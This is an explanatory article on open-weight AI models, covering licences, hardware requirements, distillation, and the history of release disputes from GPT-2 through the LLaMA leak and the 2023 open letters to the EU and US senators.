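# Open letters on open-weight AI models, and what AI developers say and do about releasing model weights

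## What it means to release model weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns during training until the system can predict text well. The weights hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, the network's design and a fairly small program can run the model.

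Some developers post a model's weights on the internet, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (an API), and their models are "closed". Since 2023, companies, investors and volunteer communities have published open letters asking governments to keep open-weight releases legal, and critics have replied that some models are too dangerous to release this way. Both sides rely on a few technical and legal facts about what downloading the weights involves.

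### What the downloader gains and the developer gives up

A customer of a closed model sends text to the seller's servers and gets text back. The seller can read the request, refuse it, swap in a different version of the model or close the account. The developer can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded copy of the weights. Meta says in the *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for Llama, its family of open-weight models, that it cannot see what people type into downloaded copies or what the models produce. That privacy may be the only reason a hospital with patient records chooses an open-weight model.

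A downloaded copy of the weights also remains usable after the developer stops offering the model. Meta's download page no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B and points visitors to Llama 3.3 70B instead, but a company that built a product on the older model and kept the file can keep using it. Customers of a closed model lose access on the day the seller retires it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter with more than 270 signatories, relies heavily on this point, saying that customers do not want to be locked in to one provider.

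People who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples so that the weights change. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Some sellers of closed models offer fine-tuning too, but they run the job on their own machines and can turn it down. Nobody can block fine-tuning on a private copy, even if it undoes the training that developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests.

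Releasing weights lets outsiders inspect a model only in part. Researchers with the weights can measure what happens inside the network as it works, which a chat window does not allow, but they cannot tell directly from them what data the developer used. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that an auditor with only the weights cannot repeat the training or find out where a bias came in. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that models of unknown origin might "phone home" with users' data. Weights are only numbers and cannot contact anyone by themselves, so the likelier route is the software around them. That is still a reason for care, since the standard command for running Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, includes an option that lets code supplied with the model run on the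 user's machine.

Releasing weights also means that the developer loses control over the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the company's two open-weight models of August 2025, warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. If the developer of a closed model learns of a new way to extract weapons advice from it, they can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but can't recall copies of the old one. The Microsoft letter, which argues for open release, concedes that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" once they are out, and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two camps therefore largely agree that release is irreversible, but disagree about how much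 that matters.

Safety testing therefore has to happen before release and cover versions of the model that do not exist yet. OpenAI tried to do this by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might. It reported in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the resulting models stayed below the level it classes as "High" capability. This is a much better test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests, but OpenAI cannot recall the downloaded weights if somebody later finds a better method of fine-tuning.

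### Between closed and open

Developers can release a model partly or fully. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. Irene Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most of the model files discussed here.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
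| Fully closed | Whatever the developer chooses to show | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Wider access in steps, with time between them to study misuse | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from the customer's own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
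| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Solaiman argues that each step towards openness makes outside research and audits easier and risks harder to control. A gradient seems to describe what outsiders can learn, but the developer's control doesn't decline gradually. As long as access goes no further than an API, the developer can still track users, limit how fast they send requests and shut them out. It loses all of these controls at once when it makes the weights downloadable, and most disputes over open weights are about that step.

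Developers have tried to limit who gets a model's weights by giving the file only to approved people. Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share files with colleagues, though she still sees some use in it. Her paper also describes how Stability AI's plan for a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, failed. The company first offered the model as a hosted service and intended to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

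At the open end, the argument is about words. The Open Source Initiative (2024) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must also supply what a person would need to modify it properly:

- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
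- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Few well-known models are that open. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested its definition of open source AI passed the research models Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The organisation adds that these results are not certifications. Solaiman puts BLOOM at the fully open end, but the volunteers thought it would probably pass only with different legal terms, since a developer can publish every component and still restrict what people do with them.

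Some critics find even this standard too weak. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that it permits secret training data. In his view, the data are the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold them makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that the law often forbids sharing data that a developer may lawfully train on, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed the definition for saying clearly what does not count as open source, but called the data-sharing rules contentious. Schneier has a point about reproducibility, but the dispute has little bearing on the open letters, because most of the models that companies and governments argue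 about don't meet even the weaker standard and are more accurately called "open-weight".

### What the licences allow

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also accepts a licence. The permissive ones, Apache 2.0 and MIT, are ordinary software licences that allow almost anything, including selling the result. The MIT text, reproduced in lightly altered form in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, grants the right "to deal in the Software without restriction" if certain notices stay attached. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, but gpt-oss is not open-source by the Open Source Initiative's definition because OpenAI described its training data in only a few sentences.

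Meta releases Llama 4 under its own license, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), which lets most companies use the model commercially for free. Any company that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. Companies that pass that threshold later don't need permission. Anyone who distributes a product built on the model must display "Built with Llama". A separate use policy prohibits using the model to operate critical infrastructure, among other things, and does not license the models that handle images as well as text to people and companies based in the European Union. If a licensee breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the licensee must then delete the files.

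Meta calls the Llama licence a "bespoke commercial license" in its FAQ. It nonetheless promoted Llama as open source for years, and the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accuses it of "open washing", on the grounds that the terms discriminate between users and restrict fields of use. That complaint seems plainly correct on the wording of the licence.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has moved away from permissive terms. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared its licences in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was the MIT text plus a paragraph requiring very large businesses to display the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3, released a year later, requires any company that sells access to models as a service and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate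 agreement. The newsletter Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Such clauses bind identifiable companies that have something to lose. They do very little to stop someone who downloads the weights anonymously to do harm, and requiring users to delete a model gives the developer less control than being able to switch it off.

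### Why a free download may still be out of reach

To answer at a useful speed, a model has to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. A simple rule gives the amount it needs:

memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The larger of OpenAI's two models, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in 2 bytes, which would make about 234 GB, nearly three times what an 80 GB chip can hold. OpenAI instead rounded most of the weights to a coarser format that takes 4.25 bits, or about 0.53 bytes, each. If every weight used this format, the file would be about 62 GB. The actual file is 65 GB (60.8 GiB) because a small part of the network keeps its higher precision. It fits on one 80 GB chip with some room left for the text the model is working on. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 GB, so it can run on a good personal computer.

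Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card confirms the reported size of 2.8 trillion parameters, in the same 4-bit format. The rule gives a download of roughly 1.5 TB, and Willison found it to be 1.56 TB, about 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Both models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word): 5.1 billion in gpt-oss-120b and 104 billion in Kimi K3. This design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the other parameters.

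Just holding the K3 file would take twenty 80 GB chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that the model "can barely fit" on a server with eight of Nvidia's large B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200 chips. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 chips to serve many users efficiently. Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company, ran the model on 32 older 80 GB chips at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use.

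Most people who use Kimi K3 will therefore never download it, but will rent it from a company that has. Willison counted seven such providers on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them charging exactly what Moonshot charges. Users can switch between these providers. Customers of the leading closed models can often switch too, but only among hosts that the developer has authorised, and the Kimi K3 licence gives Moonshot a similar say over large hosts. Renting is less private than running your own copy, since the host handles your text. A very large model is also harder for a casual wrongdoer to run, but its size gives little protection against a criminal group or a government that can afford $64 an hour.

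### Distillation

Developers can sometimes copy a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model, often a smaller one, to produce similar answers. This works on closed models as well as open-weight ones. The seller of a closed model can watch for accounts that send suspicious volumes of requests and cut them off, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see such use and has only the licence to restrict it. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using the models' outputs to train other models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta has allowed this, on condition that anyone who distributes the resulting model puts "Llama" at the start of its name. The Microsoft letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve and evaluate models, and asks lawmakers to treat unlawful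 extraction from closed models as a separate problem.

### Who takes part, and how they earn

Companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, charge subscriptions and per-token fees. A free model of similar quality threatens those prices, so these companies have a commercial reason to dislike open release, in addition to any concerns about safety. Developers who publish weights often sell access too. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets such a company use computers that others have paid for while it keeps selling its own subscriptions and API access. OpenAI describes its open models as a complement to its paid ones and sends developers who want image input or built-in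 tools to its API.

Chip makers earn money from any model that runs on their hardware. AMD, for example, published instructions for fitting Kimi K3 onto eight of its chips. Cloud hosts rent out machines by the hour or sell a model's answers by the token, and an open-weight release gives them a product that someone else paid to train. Application builders, who sell coding assistants or office software with a model inside, pay for those answers, so they benefit from low prices and from being able to switch. Investors hold stakes in all these kinds of companies.

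Volunteer groups have no comparable income at stake and want open releases as material for research. EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, published its early language models together with the dataset used to train them, and more than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM through the BigScience project. EleutherAI signed the July 2026 letter, as did Nvidia, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

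## 2019 to 2022: the first disputes over release

When OpenAI (2015) launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. In the version of the launch post now on the company's website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day after the launch, quotes the same sentence as ending "as is possible safely". The promise may therefore have been conditional on safety from the start, although nobody had said when safety would outweigh openness.

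Ilya Sutskever, the research director, took up that question three weeks later, in an email to his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 2 January 2016. He was writing about an essay on what might happen if AI improved very suddenly. The argument was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and thought it fine not to share the science. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

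OpenAI (2024) published this exchange on 5 March to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a motive to choose emails that helped its case. The email is still good evidence that OpenAI's leaders expected to become more closed well before they had a product to protect. OpenAI also said publicly, in its 2018 Charter, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

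### GPT-2, in four steps

OpenAI first acted on that warning on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on text from 8 million web pages. The model could write passages that read almost like human writing, though it usually took a few tries. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and released a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that the decision might be wrong.

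In May OpenAI adopted a staged release plan, under which it would publish increasingly large versions and meanwhile share the bigger ones with selected partners.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | It was withholding the full model for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
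| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The date of the last step comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).)

The partners tested some of the fears. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes research at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist probably would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, a later Cornell survey gave the three larger models credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That is reasonable for a single release, but a developer who compares each model only with the one already out can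 justify a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and got it to produce propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector is wrong about 5% of both machine-written and human-written posts. It will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged posts will have been written by people.

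OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse is weaker than it sounds, because the company could not see what people did with downloaded copies. It looked for signs such as online discussion, code and documentation, and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

By then, OpenAI's delay no longer kept a model like the full-size GPT-2 from the public. In late August, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling had published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests they ran.

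### What the critics said

Most critics accepted that people could misuse GPT-2 but objected to how OpenAI had responded. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping quiet about a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. The EFF seems right that the phrase didn't fit, since no maker could fix people's readiness to believe fake news and OpenAI had set no date for disclosure. OpenAI's later staged release partly answered this criticism, because it at least had an intended endpoint.

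Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, said in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* that withholding the model would harm students and researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious groups from copying the work. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called OpenAI's handling of the release a publicity stunt.

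Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He thought society must restrict the first kind, but the second loses most of its power once everyone knows about it. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Knowing that text may be fake also does little to prevent harm from spam or mass-produced abuse, two of the uses OpenAI had listed. Zhang's distinction is still useful, though, because someone can accept his case for releasing GPT-2 and still oppose releasing a model that gives real help with a biological weapon.

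Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because the model was the best tool for detecting its own text. This was only partly true, because in May OpenAI had published large sets of sample texts from all four sizes of the model, which researchers could use to build detectors without the weights.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that OpenAI's staged release had not been very useful, because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Allen Institute for AI and the start-up AI21 Labs followed it that year by holding back the largest versions of their own text generators. It remained unclear who should decide on such releases. *On the Opportunities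 and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford, suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

Connor Leahy, a student, spent about 200 hours and €600–800 making his own copy of GPT-2, using free computing from Google as well. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019 and invited people to argue him out of it. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes him at length, an hour's talk with OpenAI staff did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him to hold the model back, arguing that somebody would one day build something dangerous and that researchers should already be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy gave up little by agreeing, since his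 copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released. A year later he helped found the group that did the most to make large models publicly available.

### GPT-3 stays on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On 11 June 2020 it began selling access through an API, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights:

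- sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work;
- the models were so large that only bigger companies could run them, whereas an API would let small ones use them too;
- OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source release "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses appear.

The second reason is the weakest. GPT-3 was hard to run, since its weights take up 350 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, which justifies offering an API but not withholding the weights. OpenAI could have done both, as several developers do now. The first reason does require keeping the weights secret, because rival hosts would have undercut OpenAI's prices. The third does too, and OpenAI used the control it kept. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and cut off those used for harassment, spam or deception. It could also loosen its rules over time, and on 18 November 2021 it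 dropped the waiting list, crediting better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

The commercial and safety reasons supported the same decision, so outsiders could not tell how much each mattered. Microsoft (2020) made this harder still on 22 September 2020, when it announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and said the deal would help democratise AI. The licence gave one of the world's largest companies special rights to the leading language model. The EFF had warned in 2019 that computing power and data were already concentrating AI research in a few organisations, and that OpenAI's example would encourage private laboratories to publish less.

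### EleutherAI's case for release

Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group published its training dataset, the Pile, at the end of that year. In 2021 it released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, followed in early 2022. Stella Biderman, a leading member, later wrote in a statement to US senators that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research into the capabilities and biases of such models.

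EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* bases the case for release on a concern for safety. The group argued that some safety research, especially the study of what happens inside a network, requires the weights of a large model. It considered models the size of GPT-3 safe enough to study because GPT-3 had been in use for some time without a catastrophe, and it thought researchers should learn what they could before more dangerous models arrived. EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

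EleutherAI also thought that secrecy was futile. It estimated that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed that a simple design works with enough spending. Companies and institutes in several countries were already training similar models. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause nearly all the harm, and that they could get the technology anyway. It added that putting a model behind a paid API had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre", since this costs a company almost nothing and does not stop cheap troll farms.

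EleutherAI's argument depends heavily on that assumption about who causes the harm. The assumption fits state-run disinformation fairly well but fits spam and harassment badly, because many people with little money or skill can do both, and keeping the weights private does hinder them. Replication was also slower than the argument implies. EleutherAI's largest model came out more than a year and a half after GPT-3 and had about a ninth of the parameters, so OpenAI's secrecy did delay public access to a model of that size.

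### Three releases in 2022

Meta took a position between the two camps in May 2022 with OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but Meta gave the full weights only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness*, Meta said that many more people needed access to such models for reproducible research, and that academics, civil society, policymakers and industry should draw up guidelines together. The release addressed Anandkumar's complaint about researchers with few resources, at least for those Meta approved, but the approved researchers could still pass the files on.

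BigScience, the volunteer project that Hugging Face coordinated, went further in July with BLOOM. Anyone could download the 176-billion-parameter model, but its licence banned certain uses, including giving medical advice, and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same bans. The idea dated from around the time of the GPT-2 dispute, when researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM drafted what they called Responsible AI Licenses. BigScience thus gave up technical control and tried to handle misuse by law, though a licence does little against an anonymous spammer. Because of the bans, BLOOM also did not qualify as "open source".

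Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August, under a licence of the same family. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, argued that the public deserved more trust with such technology than a small, unelected group of companies. The model ran on an ordinary gaming computer, so OpenAI's point about size did not apply. It had a filter for sexual and violent images, which users could switch off. The weights had leaked before the release, which showed that a developer may not be able to choose when it gives up control.

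### The arguments that came later

By the end of 2022, both sides had made most of the arguments that the open letters would use. Supporters of release cited research access and the concentration of power in a few companies, while opponents cited misuse and the fact that released weights cannot be taken back. Misuse had a narrower meaning then than it did later. OpenAI's lists of misuses from 2019 and 2020 cover deception, spam and abuse, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure.

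Participants in these early disputes rarely discussed national competition, and they did not discuss customers' control over their own systems. EleutherAI mentioned the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0, but only as proof that the technology was spreading, and drew no conclusion about which country should lead. In 2020 OpenAI could present its API as a benefit to small businesses, because few of them had yet built anything on a language model that they might lose. Both themes appear in OpenAI's (2024) comment to a US government inquiry in March 2024. OpenAI listed running models on one's own devices as a benefit of open weights, and said that "the best American AI ecosystem" would include both open and closed releases.

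## 2023: the Llama leak and the first open letters

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. As with the largest OPT model of 2022, it sent the weights to researchers it approved. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said it had set these limits to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

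LLaMA attracted more interest than OPT because it was very good for its size. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most standard tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. The 13-billion version's weights take up 26 GB, or about 6.5 GB when rounded to 4 bits each, which is small enough to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory.

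### A week until the leak

Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when a torrent of the model appeared on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak, telling Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its way of releasing models balanced responsibility and openness.

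Meta also sent copyright notices, and the code-hosting site GitHub took at least one copy offline. Notices could not stop the torrent, because people who download a torrent pass pieces of the file directly to each other, without a central host. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook. Researchers at Stanford, who had the weights for research, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. This early case of cheap distillation cost them less than $600 and produced Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions fairly well.

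Guzman (2023) reported that week, in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, that the leak had revived the argument over open and closed research. The leak was also good evidence for Solaiman's earlier warning that giving weights only to approved people is an unreliable barrier, since LLaMA's weights leaked after seven days.

### The senators' questions

On 6 June the leaders of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, includes the full letter. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, so distributing it with such weak protection came close to publishing it.

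The senators also complained that Meta had done little to make the model refuse harmful requests. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a son who needs money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The comparison is a little unfair, since ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not yet trained to behave as an assistant. But anyone with the torrent had that raw model, so the senators were right about what Meta had put into circulation. They had an even stronger case about Meta's documentation, which covered bias in some detail but barely mentioned what would happen if the weights got out.

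They gave Meta nine days to answer nine sets of questions. The questions included how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a closed environment on its own machines. They also asked whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model was too capable to release. Meta first published such a policy in February 2025.

Hawley and Blumenthal accepted that full access to a model allows research that closed systems make difficult, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. They did not ask for a ban. The likely harms they listed (spam, fraud, malware, harassment) were similar to those OpenAI had listed in 2019.

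### Llama 2 and its 99 supporters

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta (2023) dropped the approval process and released Llama 2, free for research and most commercial use. Anyone who accepted the terms could download it. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, became the "preferred partner" and offered Llama 2 on its cloud.

Meta addressed some of the senators' objections this time. It supplied versions fine-tuned for conversation, had staff and outside testers try to provoke harmful answers, and published the models' known weaknesses. But it loosened its control over access. Meta wrote that it believed open access was "safer" because many developers could test the models and find problems quickly. That is a sound reason to expect better future versions, but finding problems does less to fix copies people have already downloaded.

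Llama 2's licence did not cover the largest companies and banned using the model to improve rival language models. In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, Robison (2023) read these terms as a way to exclude competitors. The Open Source Initiative asked Meta to stop calling the model open source, and warned in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that bans on work with controlled substances or critical infrastructure could block projects that benefit the public.

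Alongside the release, Meta (2023) published a statement of support with 99 names. The statement is three sentences long, has no addressee and makes no request. It argues that openness brings scrutiny and trust, and that "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology."

Most signatories stood to gain from a free model. Seven came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, including both founders, and three from the start-up investor Y Combinator. Managers at Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm signed, as did the heads of Shopify, Dropbox and DoorDash, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and later Meta's AI chief. A large minority were academics and digital-rights advocates, many from Africa and Latin America, where few institutions could have paid to train such a model. Because the statement used the word "today's", someone could sign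 it and still oppose releasing a more dangerous model later. Meta used the same qualification in its announcement.

### European researchers ask for room

The first appeals to governments came from Europe, and from people with much less money. LAION, a German non-profit, had assembled the captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion. On 29 March 2023 it launched a petition to the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A week earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

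Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, replied that a pause would hold back public researchers while companies and states carried on in secret. They asked instead for a publicly funded computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would train open models and contain safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those used in biology labs. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures.

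The graded laboratories are hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. If some experiments are dangerous enough to need secure rooms, some of the resulting models are probably too dangerous to post online, and the petition gives no rule for identifying them.

LAION's next letter had a more specific target. The EU was drafting its AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Parliament was about to add duties for "foundation models", meaning large models that others adapt to many tasks. LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), dated 28 April, introduced an open letter to the Parliament with three requests:

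- make sure that open-source research can reasonably comply with the Act, with exemptions from rules meant for closed services where appropriate;
- set duties in proportion to the actual risk of a model;
- build public supercomputing facilities for AI research.

Two organisations and 27 individuals, nearly all of them professors or researchers and most in Germany, supported LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. The letter repeats the familiar arguments about transparency and competition, and adds two that had played little part in the disputes over GPT-2 and GPT-3: that organisations could adapt an open model without handing private data to a supplier, and that Europe would depend on "a handful of foreign and proprietary firms" for essential technology if it discouraged open research. American supporters of open weights later made a similar argument about China.

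The Parliament adopted its position in June. On 26 July, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper for the negotiators who would settle the final text. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, Hugging Face has a business built around the models it hosts, and the other four are non-profits.

EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* is the most useful of the year's documents because it goes through the draft clause by clause. The Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to run a quality management system. The six organisations pointed out that this presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law, and a volunteer project has neither. Developers would also have to keep documents for ten years, although EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal existence. They would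 have to log energy use on computers they didn't own. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* expressed the more general fear that the Act would treat shared projects as commercial products.

Open Future's announcement of the same title (2023) says that the paper does not propose a full exemption for open models. All foundation models would still have to meet duties on transparency, data, documentation and risk assessment, while the heavier duties would fall on commercial models or on those above some threshold of capability or scale. This was a modest request, and it is hard to see how granting it for the small research models of the time would have reduced safety.

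On 21 September, LAION asked for more in a third letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), which urged the EU to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. It compared open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a worldwide community finds and fixes. The letter's supporters included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the board of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

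### The case for holding some models back

OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had taken the opposite view in March, the day after the company launched GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data. "We were wrong", he told The Verge about OpenAI's early openness. He argued that publishing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and predicted that everyone would see this within a few years. Confino (2023) quoted OpenAI's phrase "just not wise" in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, published the day Meta released Llama 2.

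Sutskever had changed his mind less than his remark suggested. He had told his co-founders in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it neared its goal. He also told The Verge that competition was, for the moment, a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety. That makes GPT-4 a poor example of restraint for the public good, but it doesn't affect his argument about later models.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the argument much more carefully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They agreed that open release had so far done much more good than harm. But they thought models might soon give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that the risks of releasing some of these models would outweigh the benefits, at least at first.

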